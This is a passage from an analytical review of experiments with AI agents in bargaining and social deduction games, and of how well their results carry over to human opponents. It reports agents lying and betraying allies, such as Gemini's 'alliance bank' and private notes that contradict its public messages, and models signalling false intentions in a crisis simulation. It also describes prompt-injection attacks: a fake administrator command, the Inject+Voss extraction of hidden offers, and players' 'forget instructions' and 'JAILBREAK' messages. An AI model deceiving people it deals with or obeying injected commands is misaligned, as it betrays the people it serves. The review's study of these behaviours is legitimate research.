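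Liang and Xu found that the instructions had the strongest influence on how the two sides split the surplus. A company that urgently needs a deal can still tell its agent to bargain as if it were in no hurry, and this choice of instructions accounted for 90% of the variation their analysis could explain. Swapping which company's model was the seller moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. The most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against models from other companies, so a generally strong model isn't necessarily a strong bargainer.

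If most of the result depends on the model's instructions, what happens during the conversation may matter less. Anyone who could guess those instructions could then predict how tough the model would be. Liang and Xu's figure can't establish this, because models with different instructions may also react differently to the same opponent.

Vaccaro and Curhan see such steadiness as an advantage, at least for researchers. They argue that an AI negotiator keeps its assigned personality more reliably than a person does, staying warm when the other side is hostile and dominant when the other side pleads. This makes experiments cleaner, but in a real negotiation the other side could be as hostile as it liked and the AI would still treat it warmly. They are proposing a research method and did not test the limits of this steadiness.

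### An opponent who changes course

Measuring adjustment directly requires an opponent who changes in a known way at a known time. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens*, did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated over many rounds. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
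|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, opponent gets 3 | You get 0, opponent gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, opponent gets 0 | You get 1, opponent gets 1 |

Over many rounds, players can gain by cooperating because a player who defects may be punished later. In the best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Singh and colleagues first had language models play against 240 such fixed strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of the strategies. The models usually cooperated with cooperative opponents and began to defect more against hostile ones. Their advantage grew more slowly against adaptive strategies, which the researchers take as a hint that the models have habits an opponent can exploit.

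In the strategy-switch experiment, the opponent follows one strategy for the first part of the game and then changes to another without warning. Adaptation speed is the number of rounds a player takes to recover after the switch, so a lower number is better. Ten people played the same kind of game as the best-performing model, with minimal instructions and no details of the opponent's strategy:

| After a switch | Rounds to recover | Cooperative moves | Payoff |
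|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3% | 3.76 ± 0.19 |
| Best-performing model | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8% | 4.01 ± 0.15 |

The model seems to have adapted faster. The paper draws that conclusion in its abstract but states the opposite in its introduction, that models adapt more slowly than people. It concludes that people cooperated more in the long run, although the figures above show them cooperating less. The paper does not explain its margins of error. If they are standard errors, the gap of 1.7 rounds could easily be due to chance with only ten people.

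The payoffs also look wrong. A player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds gets at most 3 points in each of those rounds and at most 5 in each of the others, so it can average no more than 3.66, even against an opponent who always cooperates. Yet the model's reported payoff is 4.01. The cooperation rate and the payoff can both be right only if they cover different rounds or if the payoff isn't an average per round.

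A more basic problem is deciding what counts as recovery. When a cooperative opponent turned hostile, the models' cooperation fell by around 20% and then slowly climbed back, which Singh and colleagues describe as the model gradually re-establishing a balanced response. But if the opponent now defects every time, the model earns 0 instead of 1 each time it cooperates, so it should stop cooperating for good. Some patience makes sense against an opponent who might be won back, so a useful measure would have to compare the player's moves with the best response to the opponent's new strategy.

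A short delay in reacting matters because an opponent can plan to exploit it. A player who builds trust and then defects earns 5 points a round while the other player keeps cooperating, compared with 1 once both defect. If the victim takes four rounds to react, the betrayer earns 16 more points than if the victim had defected immediately, while the victim earns only 4 fewer. If the game ends soon afterwards, the victim has no time to punish the betrayal.

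Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only half of the problem, because the opponent changes once, at a set point, and doesn't change again in response to the model noticing. People who played against the model took 4.9 rounds to recover and cooperated 69.1% of the time, but the paper doesn't report whether they worked out the model's habits or took advantage of them.

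## Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon experiments with human players

Unlike in a negotiation, most players in a social deduction game don't know who their opponents are. An AI player has to identify the liars or lie to the other players, depending on its role. Researchers have tested both tasks with human players, in several cases using the same system for both.

### How GRAIL works out who is Evil

Rahimirad and colleagues built an Avalon agent called GRAIL that plays only for Good, so its task is to find liars. They illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle in which two of five players (Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve) are Evil. Alice and Bob go on the first quest, Carol and Dave go on the second, and both quests fail. The goal is to work out how likely each player is to be Evil.

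Each failed party must have had an Evil player. There are only two Evil players, so each party had one, and Eve must be innocent. The other four each have a 50% chance of being Evil. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, failed to deduce that Eve was innocent. The wrong answer in the paper gives every player a 50% chance, which would mean an average of 2.5 Evil players rather than two. Larger models solved the puzzle, but they too struggled as games got longer.

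The calculation gets harder once a quest succeeds, because an Evil player may choose not to sabotage. Suppose that Alice and Carol go on a third quest, that it succeeds, and that Evil players sabotage 70% of the time. Four pairs of Evil players are still possible:

| Evil pair | Chance that the third quest succeeds | Probability of this pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carol | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 5% |
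| Alice and Dave | 0.3 | 18% |
| Bob and Carol | 0.3 | 18% |
| Bob and Dave | 1 | 59% |

Alice's chance of being Evil falls from 50% to 23%, and Bob's rises to 77% even though he stayed at home.

In GRAIL, a probability model handles this kind of reasoning. It tracks all players' possible roles jointly and enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. A small neural network estimates how suspicious each player's record of parties, votes and quest results looks, and passes these estimates to the model. The network was trained on more than 100,000 online games, without the chat.

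The language model reads the discussion and judges whether each player now seems more likely to be Evil, less likely, or neither. GRAIL converts each judgment into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. If β is 0.1, "more likely" multiplies the odds that a player is Evil by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which would take Bob from 77% to 83%. GRAIL keeps β close to zero early in the game and raises it later. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages, but it doesn't decide how to vote. GRAIL proposes or approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

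This design limits how much a persuasive player can sway GRAIL, since a single judgment of the chat can shift its estimate only by an amount the researchers chose. Cicero's planner gave similar protection by checking whether a promised move was in the other player's interest.

A Good team of four GRAIL agents won 75% of its games against four kinds of machine-run Evil team. Teams of DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini won 40%. GRAIL still won 75% without reading the chat when it used the smallest language model tested. Removing the probability model instead made results much worse with small language models. Most of GRAIL's skill at finding liars therefore comes from the probability model, which doesn't use language.

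An agent that relied on the largest Llama model for all its decisions did worse than the same agent with a smaller one. The researchers found that the largest model's Good players tended to give in when an Evil player asked to join the party.

### GRAIL against students

Rahimirad and colleagues then ran 15 sessions with 44 students. In each game, two students played Evil and one played Good, with AI players in the other three Good seats. One session was a student short, so a fourth AI player filled in. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini. The Good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%).

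The researchers didn't tell the students that machines were playing. They ran two groups at once so that each student could see five others in the computer lab. They also delayed the machines' messages to imitate typing and instructed the models to write like college students. Some students still noticed that they were talking to a machine, but the paper doesn't say how many. None of them distinguished GRAIL from o4-mini. Copies of GRAIL often repeated one another, which the researchers say made them easy to detect.

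Fifteen games are too few to measure a win rate well. The 95% confidence interval around GRAIL's 67% runs from about 42% to 85%, and the difference from o4-mini falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The study also had no games with four human Good players, so it can't show whether four students would have done as well against the same opponents. o4-mini was also a weak baseline. DeepSeek-R1 had been nearly as good as GRAIL against machines, but it was too slow and unreliable to use with people.

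GRAIL also benefited from holding three seats. In games between machines, the researchers varied how many of the four Good players were GRAIL agents and filled the other seats with ReCon, a simpler agent that tries to consider how its actions look to others:

| GRAIL agents on the Good team | Good team's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 68% |

A single GRAIL made almost no difference. It may have known who was Evil, but it still had to convince its teammates, and the researchers admit that its explanations are often unpersuasive. Three agents that vote alike need to persuade people much less. In the commercial game a tied vote rejects the party, and under that rule three of the six players can block any proposal they distrust. Three GRAILs voting as a bloc achieved the 67%, so one GRAIL among five people might do much worse.

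Students who played Evil rated GRAIL's comments as slightly more helpful to the Good team than those of the human Good player, 3.9 against 3.6 out of 5. But in a separate test without human players, between 9% and 25% of GRAIL's messages contained a false statement about the game, depending on the size of the language model. In one example, a Good agent blamed Jane for a failed quest that she hadn't been on. People could easily mistake an honest error like this for a lie.

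Each student played only one game with GRAIL, so nobody could learn how it played. An Evil player who knew its voting rule might try letting an early quest succeed. In the example above, one successful quest lowered the estimated probability that Alice was Evil from 50%, too high for GRAIL to accept her, to 23%, well inside the limit. Evil can let up to two quests succeed and still win. GRAIL's network was trained on games in which Evil players presumably did this now and then, so it may already partly account for the tactic. Finding out would require repeated games against the same people.

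### The model that picked on Player 0

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), people played many games in a row and knew which players were machines. The agent was trained on the game and could play every role. It used GPT-3.5, a model from the first months of ChatGPT, so its absolute level of play is now of historical interest, but the weakness it was meant to fix is more general.

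Their version of Werewolf has two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary Villagers. The Doctor protects one player each night. On the first night the Werewolves know nothing about the others, so their best strategy is to pick a victim at random. An agent that prompted the language model for a single action clearly favoured killing Player 0. A Doctor who noticed this could protect Player 0 every time, just as a seeker could exploit a hider who favours one box.

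Better reasoning doesn't necessarily remove such a habit. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. In every game it correctly explained that it should choose at random, but it picked rock so often that an opponent who always played paper would have beaten it over time.

In Xu and colleagues' agent, a language model estimates every player's role and how far to trust them, then suggests three different actions. A much smaller network picks one at random, with probabilities it learned in training. It gained points when its side won and lost points when its side lost, with smaller rewards for steps such as voting for a Werewolf. It trained with copies of itself, its earlier versions, and six language-model characters with fixed styles, such as a quiet follower and an aggressive accuser.

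After training, the agent chose its first victim almost uniformly. It also became a better Doctor. On the first night, the untrained agent protected somebody else 38% of the time, while the trained one protected itself 94% of the time. If the Werewolves pick at random among the five players who aren't Werewolves, a Doctor who protects itself saves the victim 20% of the time. Protecting one of the other six players at random works only 13% of the time, partly because that player may be a Werewolf.

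### 160 people who knew which players were machines

Xu and colleagues put 140 people into 20 groups of seven. Each group played ten games with the trained agent in one of the seats, ten with the untrained agent, and ten with neither agent.

| Who had the seat | Win rate on the Villagers' side | Win rate as a Werewolf | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Untrained agent | 29% | 54% | 42% |
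| A person | 38% | 66% | 52% |

The trained agent did as well as a person, but with 200 games for each kind of player, the true difference could be about ten points in either direction. Wins also depend on the whole team. *Beyond Survival* (2025) points out that somebody can play badly and win thanks to strong teammates, and that a Werewolf can survive by echoing the other side while contributing little. The 52% win rate therefore shows that the trained agent was about as useful to its team as an average participant, but not that it reasoned or argued as well. The untrained agent's ten-point deficit is fairly large for a player holding one of seven seats.

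The experiment was in principle an excellent test of whether people adapt to an agent, because the players were informed opponents, knew exactly which player to watch, and had up to ten games with each agent. If they had learned to exploit the trained agent, its results should have declined from its first games with a group to its last, but Xu and colleagues report only averages over all the games. They also randomized the order of the 30 games, which is good practice for comparing the agents but gave people less chance to study one at a time.

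The other 20 participants had a better chance to learn, because each played ten games in a row with six copies of the trained agent. They won 48% of the time, and a seventh copy in the same seat won 50%. Knowing that all the other players were the same program evidently gave people no large advantage on average. Again, the paper does not report results by game order, so they could have improved from winning 40% of the first five games to 56% of the last five.

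In one published game, the AI player sided with someone who had vouched for it, a weakness that people could have exploited. The AI was the Doctor, and a human Werewolf pretending to be the Seer announced that it was innocent. The AI immediately backed the Werewolf and called for a vote against the real Seer. A human Villager found this odd, since a Werewolf might vouch for somebody just to win them over, and wrote that the two were "on the same side or just stupid". The group voted out the other Werewolf instead. That night the AI protected the Werewolf who had vouched for it, and this Werewolf killed the Villager who had objected.

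The real Seer won the argument the next day by reasoning from the rules. Four players were left, and if the player they had voted out had been innocent, two of the four would be Werewolves and the game would already be over. It wasn't over, so the Seer had told the truth. The machine accepted this and helped to vote out the second Werewolf. One game can't show how often flattery worked on the machine, but everyone knew which player it was, so anyone who had seen the flattery work could have tried it in the next game.

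Talking mattered far more in Werewolf than it seemed to in Cicero's games against copies of itself. When Xu and colleagues made their trained agent stay silent in discussions, its win rate on the Villagers' side against other copies of the agent fell from 30% to 6%. This makes sense because Diplomacy players can capture territory without talking, while a silent Seer has no way to share what they know.

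### When the machine has to lie

The trained agent made two kinds of mistakes when lying. To play a Werewolf, the language model had to reason as a Werewolf and then speak as a Villager, and it sometimes included its private reasoning in its public statements. It also contradicted its cover stories, for example by claiming to be the Doctor on one day and saying on the next that it had no information about the night. Xu and colleagues say that training made both mistakes rarer, but they don't give rates.

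The agent could also lie cleverly. In one game it spoke last, and nobody had yet claimed to be the Seer. It falsely claimed the role and accused an innocent player, and nobody had time to contradict it before the vote.

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested lying in Avalon more directly. People played games in which the Evil team was randomly assigned to be all human, partly AI or all AI. According to the thesis, Evil teams with AI members "grossly underperform" all-human ones, and teams that paired a person with an AI agent did particularly badly.

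It is surprising that a mixed team would do worse than one with no people in it. Poor coordination is one possible reason. If both Evil players join a party and sabotage the quest, the group sees two votes to fail and knows that both were in the party. If each leaves the sabotage to the other, the quest succeeds. They can't openly discuss who should do it. Two copies of a model, or two people, might tend to make compatible choices, while a person and a model might guess wrong about each other. Diplomacy agents from different training runs had the same trouble supporting each other's attacks. The votes on quests with two Evil members would show whether this explanation is right.

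In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) studied reasoning, persuasion and deception in Secret Hitler, a game in which a minority of Fascists pose as Liberals. Bauer compared language models with rule-based programs and human games, and reports a gap between the models' conversational ability and their strategic depth.

Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people deceive better than language models, but their evidence is mixed. In games between machines, GRAIL usually became very confident about who was Evil by the later rounds. Against students, its suspicions still tended to be right, but it was less certain. Better lying could explain the difference, but beginners may also be hard to read because they play erratically, which can make a confused Good player look Evil.

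The win rates don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion. Evil teams of students won 5 of 15 games against three GRAIL agents and a student. Against three GRAIL agents and one ReCon agent, an Evil team of o4-mini agents won 2 of 20 games and an Evil team of ReCon agents won 12 of 20. By that measure, the students were better than the o4-mini agents and possibly worse than the ReCon agents.

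Written records also provide contrary evidence. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was less accurate at identifying the mafia in games played by GPT-4o agents than in games played by people. However, the agents only had to fool other agents, and people might have judged them differently.

### Training a model to be persuasive

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, trained a small model to rewrite another agent's messages so that the next speaker was more likely to give a useful reply. They tested it in Werewolf with 16 volunteers, ten of whom had played before. Each volunteer played five games with six AI agents drawn from a pool of six types.

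| Player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | 40.0% |
| Simple prompted agent | 20.7% |
| The same agent with rewritten messages | 28.8% |
| LSPO, a stronger trained agent | 41.3% |
| LSPO with rewritten messages | 44.1% |

The human volunteers won 40% of their games, but they played only 80, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way. That is too wide to rank them against the top agents, although Zhang and colleagues say that their best agent surpassed the humans. Xu and colleagues' agent, rebuilt on a newer model, also took part and won 39% of its games.

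These figures also combine results from both roles. Werewolves won most of the same researchers' games between machines, so a player who drew that role more often would look more skilful. Because five of the six other players at each machine's table were also machines, the extra wins may come mostly from persuading machines.

The volunteers' votes should be better evidence about people. Zhang and colleagues report that volunteers voted least often against the team's best agent, 0.39 times a game, compared with 1.58 times for the simple prompted agent. However, these numbers look too high. If all six types of agent appeared equally often, the one person in each game would have cast about 5.5 votes, but a person votes once a day and a seven-player game normally lasts three or four days at most.

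### Hiding in a group chat

An AI agent playing with people may be hiding that it is an AI as well as hiding its role. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) studied this in *Time to Talk*, using Mafia games with an open chat where anyone could write at any time. In the first 21 games, 64 people played in groups that each included one AI agent. They knew one player was an AI but not which one, and everyone got a new name for each game.

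In an open chat, an agent has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. Eckhaus and colleagues had Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, make the two decisions separately. The agent repeatedly chooses whether to write or wait. It is encouraged to speak up if it has sent less than its share of the messages and told to listen if it has sent more. This balance matters because the most talkative player in a round was especially likely to be voted out. The agent also waits one second per word before each message appears, to imitate typing.

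The agent timed its messages well, sending 4.3 per daytime discussion at intervals similar to those of people, who sent 4.5. Its style was less convincing, as its messages averaged nearly 11 words and people's about four. In one sample chat, the agent wrote within half a minute of the start that it was still figuring out its thoughts, and a player replied, "Jackie still thinking? we just started".

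After each game, most people (59.6%) correctly named the agent, whereas a random guess among about seven other players would be right only about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nonetheless describe people as struggling to detect it.

People found a larger model harder to identify. The published version of *Time to Talk* covers 33 games, some of them with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and people failed to identify this larger agent more than 85% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In the 12 additional games, the agent sent only 64 messages, or about five a game, compared with ten a game in the earlier ones. If those 12 games used the larger model, it may have been harder to spot partly because it said less. A computer program could still distinguish the agents' messages from people's.

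The agents won about as often as people, both as mafia and as ordinary players. This is weak evidence of skill at lying, because with two or three mafia among about eight players, an agent with a randomly assigned role would have been mafia in only five or six of the first 21 games.

### Do models detect better than they deceive?

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

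| Study | Machine's task | What people knew | Players in a game | Games with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimirad and colleagues | Finding liars | Nothing about machines | 3 people, 3 machines | 15 with GRAIL, 15 with o4-mini |
| Xu and colleagues, mostly human groups | Both | Which player was the machine | 6 people, 1 machine | 200 for each agent |
| Xu and colleagues, mostly machine groups | Both | Which players were machines | 1 person, 6 machines | 200 |
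| Zhang and colleagues | Both | Not stated | 1 person, 6 machines | 80 |
| Eckhaus and colleagues | Both | That one player was a machine | 6 to 11 people, 1 machine | 21, later 33 |

Meta set out to recruit expert players when it tested its Diplomacy agents, but none of these studies did. GRAIL's opponents were novices, and two of the volunteers in Zhang and colleagues' study had never heard of the rules. An agent that matches these participants may therefore play well below the level of a good Werewolf player.

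The case that AI agents detect deception better than they deceive rests mainly on GRAIL's success as Good and the failure of AI agents as Evil in *Secret Robot*. Detection may be easier because votes and quest results are public, and a program can reliably check every combination of roles against the full record. Liars also leave traces that people overlook. In *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, a simple classifier told mafia from innocent players with 70.3% accuracy, better than the human players managed. Deception may be harder because it requires a story that stays consistent for the whole game and that other people find believable.

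But GRAIL had a purpose-built probability model and a network trained on a huge number of games, so comparing it with language models that had to lie doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the preparation. The o4-mini agents also had to find liars, but without such help, and their team won only 27% of its games against students.

The fairest comparison uses one agent in both roles, with a person in the same seat as the baseline. Xu and colleagues' results allow this:

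| Difference from a person's win rate | Finding liars | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | −2 points | +1 point |
| Untrained agent | −9 points | −12 points |

The untrained agent won 54% of its games as a Werewolf and 29% on the Villagers' side. The Werewolves have the easier game, and people won even more often than the agent in that role, so the agent's higher win rate as a Werewolf isn't evidence of a talent for lying. Compared with people, the untrained agent did poorly on both sides and the trained agent was about average on both. Each difference has a margin of error of around 13 points, so this experiment doesn't rule out a moderate gap, but it gives no sign of one.

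Programs built to track the evidence can therefore find liars well, at least among beginners, and some AI agents have been poor at lying to people. It remains unclear whether the same language model is better at detecting lies than at telling them. Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. Newer ones may not have the same weaknesses, since most people in *Time to Talk* spotted the small model but hardly anyone spotted the larger one.

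## Tournaments between models, and a betrayal game opened to the public

Games with people are slow and expensive, so most evidence about newer models comes from games played only by machines. Researchers can run thousands of these and repeat them whenever a new model comes out. But a model that beats other machines may not beat people. DORA did very well against SearchBot but ranked only 32nd of 43 in Diplomacy games with people.

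### Off-the-shelf models at Diplomacy

The software behind *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes the board to an off-the-shelf model in text, including each unit's neighbours, the nearest enemies and the legal moves. In the main comparison, the tested model always played France, and Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral, played the other six countries. Each tested model played 20 games, which ended no later than the game year 1925.

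The score is the number of years France survived past 1900 plus its number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. A France that kept only its three starting centres until 1925 would score 28. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot 40.6, and Google's small Gemma 3 29.4. The ranking correlates at 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. It therefore probably reflects general ability, but it doesn't show how hard o3 would be for a human Diplomacy player to beat.

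Small models may also be unusually easy to attack. Mistral-Small, which is about the size of Devstral-Small, ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time, but only 24% of the time after the researchers rewrote its instructions to demand constant attack. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. Constant attack works well against neighbours who mostly stand still, but six human opponents would notice which player was growing and could combine against that player.

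GPT-4o judged that four models also broke between 35% and 51% of the promises it identified. They broke promises of support most often, at rates of 66% to 76%. The researchers suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most. Incompetence could explain some of the broken promises, since the same models often got support orders wrong and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. These rates are per promise, so they aren't comparable with Cicero's rates per message.

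In another experiment, Mistral-Small played every country except Turkey, and all of them started out hostile to Turkey. The model playing Turkey tried one method of persuasion at a time. Lies improved another country's attitude in 11% of attempts, and prompt injection did so in 31%. Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow its opponent's instructions instead of its own. In this experiment, it was a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey and to answer "Yes, my liege". Gaining allies this way would make a model look persuasive in a tournament between models, but the trick would be useless against people.

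### Werewolf rankings

Foaster, an AI developer, ran a Werewolf round-robin among seven models, with ten matches per pair. In each match, one model played both werewolves and the other played all four villagers. GPT-5 came first and GPT-OSS, which OpenAI lets anyone download, came last. Ten matches is a small sample for comparing two models, because even if they were equally good, one or the other would win seven or more about 34% of the time.

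Each model got separate Elo ratings as werewolf and villager. In the Elo system, a side rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Foaster's own examples suggest that a model's strength in a role depends on its opponent, which a single number can't capture. In one game, the real Seer exposed a werewolf played by Grok 4. The werewolf claimed to be the real Seer, its partner backed the claim, and the remaining GPT-OSS villager believed them. Grok 4's werewolves backed each other the same way against Qwen3 villagers, but those villagers noticed that the two always moved together and eliminated both. We can't tell from an average over such games whether human villagers would respond more like GPT-OSS or Qwen3.

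In February 2026, Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena, a site where models compete at games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, and credits them with spotting players whose votes didn't match their public claims. The same month, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models attempted deception without being told to, signalling intentions they did not mean to act on. Every player in both contests was a model, so neither shows whether people would have been fooled.

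### MIT's negotiation competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). An earlier analysis of about 120,000 of them, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), reports that every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than models.

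The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached more deals, but on worse terms, while dominant agents got better terms from the deals they reached. Suppose a cold agent gets 60 points per deal but reaches a deal in only half of its negotiations, while a warm one gets 50 points and reaches a deal in 80%. If a failed negotiation earns zero points, the warm agent averages 40 points and the cold one 30. In the actual negotiations over several issues, warm agents came out ahead overall. An entry called "The Art of the Deal", told to use ruthless tactics, struggled because other agents kept walking away.

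That finding could well apply to human opponents, since people also refuse deals they find insulting. But how much warmth helps depends on how readily the other side walks away, and here the other side was always GPT-4o-mini, with an explicit reminder that it could walk away.

The overall winner, NegoMate, analyzed its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. Its instructions included safeguards to stop opponents from extracting this analysis. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed.

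The safeguards were useful because of an entry called Inject+Voss. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers ranging from an opening bid to a best and final one, and promised that the answer "will not be visible to me". It then pushed back on anything worse than the offers its opponent had revealed. No agent claimed more value, but its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise the request as inappropriate. Inject+Voss would therefore lose its main advantage against a person.

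In the earlier analysis, 259 people had also completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, which is fewer than eight per agent if they were spread evenly over 200 or more agents. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent. They report that people's and agents' ratings of how a negotiation felt correlate at 0.54, and take this as a sign that their findings extend to people. However, each point in that comparison is one human participant, so the correlation may show only that both sides rate a pleasant conversation highly. A stronger test would check whether the agents that got the most from other agents also got the most from people.

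### Alliances that have to end

One project did put the same models into So Long Sucker with and without people. Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed the game in 1950. Four players each start with chips of their own colour and take turns putting chips on piles. A player whose chip matches the one beneath it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips must get some from another player or drop out, so everyone needs allies, even though only the last player left wins.

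*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) is an online write-up by a developer who posts as lout332. In January 2026, four models played 146 games against each other, with three, five or seven chips per player. The developer then put the game on a public website, where a person could play against three models.

| Model | Win rate against models, 3 chips | Win rate against models, 7 chips | Win rate with a person in the game |
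|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 70% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 0% | 9.4% |

Gemini often won the long games with a scheme it called an "alliance bank". It offered to hold an ally's chips, promised to return them, and then announced that the bank had closed. The developer gave the models an optional tool for private notes and found 107 cases in which a note contradicted what the model told the others. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow and then proposed to Yellow that they work together.

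In 16 further games among four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared. The copies talked constantly about taking turns and won about equally often. The developer interprets this as Gemini cooperating with equals and exploiting the weak. A simpler possible explanation is that copies of one model tend to propose and accept the same arrangement, as copies of the same Diplomacy agent settle on compatible moves. Either way, Gemini's behaviour depended heavily on the other players, which is a reason to be careful about predicting what it would do with people.

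The 70% figure is uncertain. An earlier version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reported that Gemini won 90% of the seven-chip games and GPT-OSS 10%, and the later version does not explain the change. Every seven-chip figure in both versions is a multiple of ten, so there may have been as few as ten games. Seven wins in ten would still be well above the 25% baseline, but would give only a rough estimate of Gemini's win rate.

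### 605 games with a person

People won 535 of the 605 games they finished between 19 January and 19 February 2026. That is 88.4%, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and the gap is far too large to be luck. The players knew they were facing AI, since that was the point of the website.

Gemini's fall from 70% to 3.7% is less informative than it looks, because 3.7% is about average for a machine in these games. Machines won 70 of the 605 games and held three seats in each, so the average machine seat won 3.9% of the time. In the 226 games where a person faced Gemini, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2, the machines together won 12.4%. Even if Gemini had still taken 70% of the machines' wins, it would have won only about 9% of those games.

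Gemini didn't do that either, so its lead over the other models seems to have disappeared once a person joined. This is the project's best evidence that rank among models may not carry over to games with people. The comparison may be flawed, though, because the write-up doesn't give the number of chips in the public games. Gemini had won only 9% of three-chip games without people, so if many of the public games were short, it had little lead to lose.

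The public games hardly tested the write-up's further conclusion that AI deception works on machines but not on people. The phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times across all these games, so Gemini's best tactic was rarely tried. The developer counts 1,245 manipulative phrases in the public games, but 1,000 of these are "as promised", which an honest player could also write.

People also had the advantage of weak opponents. Gemini had won most of its long games against GPT-OSS, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and none of the models was the strongest available even in January 2026. Commenters on *So Long Sucker*, a post about the project on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem. Kimi K2 held at least half of the machine seats in the public games, and one player reported that it kept making up who held which chips. The developer agreed that Kimi K2 had trouble keeping track of the game and said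 bigger models cost too much to run for a wider tournament.

### Did the machines defeat each other?

The developer attributes the human advantage to the machines fighting among themselves. When a machine captured a pile, it targeted another machine 86% of the time and the person 14%. In this account, the person waits while the machines weaken one another, then beats whichever machines are left.

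Most of that pattern would appear even if the machines chose targets at random. At the start, two of a machine's three opponents are machines, so random choices would hit a machine 67% of the time. That share should fall as machines drop out. People were first out in only 3.5% of games, so random targeting should have hit them at least a third of the time, more than twice the actual 14%. The machines therefore either avoided targeting the person or were unable to. Players can only lose chips that are exposed, and careful players expose fewer, so the 14% could be a result of people playing well as much as a reason they won.

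People also took an active part in the games. The write-up counts 6,572 decisions in which a person captured a pile and chose whom to hit, or about 11 a game if all of them come from finished games.

Qwen3 did best of the four original models, and the developer thinks it survived because people ignored it. Only 3.9% of people's hits fell on Qwen3, compared with 51.1% on Kimi K2. But people mostly hit whichever models were in front of them:

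| Machines facing the person | Games | Person won |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Kimi K2 | 207 | 92.8% |
| Three copies of Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS, Kimi K2 | 226 | 87.6% |
| Kimi K2, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 90 | 84.4% |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, Qwen3 | 5 | 60.0% |

These teams account for 566 of the 605 games. Kimi K2 held at least 52% of all machine seats, almost exactly its share of the hits. Qwen3 held about 5% of the seats, so people hit it at most slightly less often than its share of seats would predict. Its 9.4% win rate is also based on roughly nine wins.

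The table doesn't support the developer's claim that mixed teams are the real challenge either. The 60% comes from three human wins in five games, and three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash did better against people than either of the common mixed teams. In every line-up, the machines lacked a way to unite against the person who was winning. Three machines that could do so would be a much harder test, and GRAIL's results in Avalon suggest how much three machines can gain by acting together.

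### Twelve attempts to hijack the machines

In 12 of the public games, people tried prompt injection through the chat. One told the models to forget their instructions and trust the red player, and another typed "JAILBREAK JAILBREAK JAILBREAK". None of the models obeyed, but the people who tried it still won all 12 games. At the usual human win rate, that would happen about 23% of the time, so it doesn't show that these players were unusually good.

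Twelve improvised attempts are little evidence that these models resist injection in general. The successful attacks in *Democratizing Diplomacy* and the MIT competition imitated official instructions and targeted different models. Players here also didn't have much reason to refine an attack, because people could win nine times in ten by playing normally.

### Unfinished games and bugs

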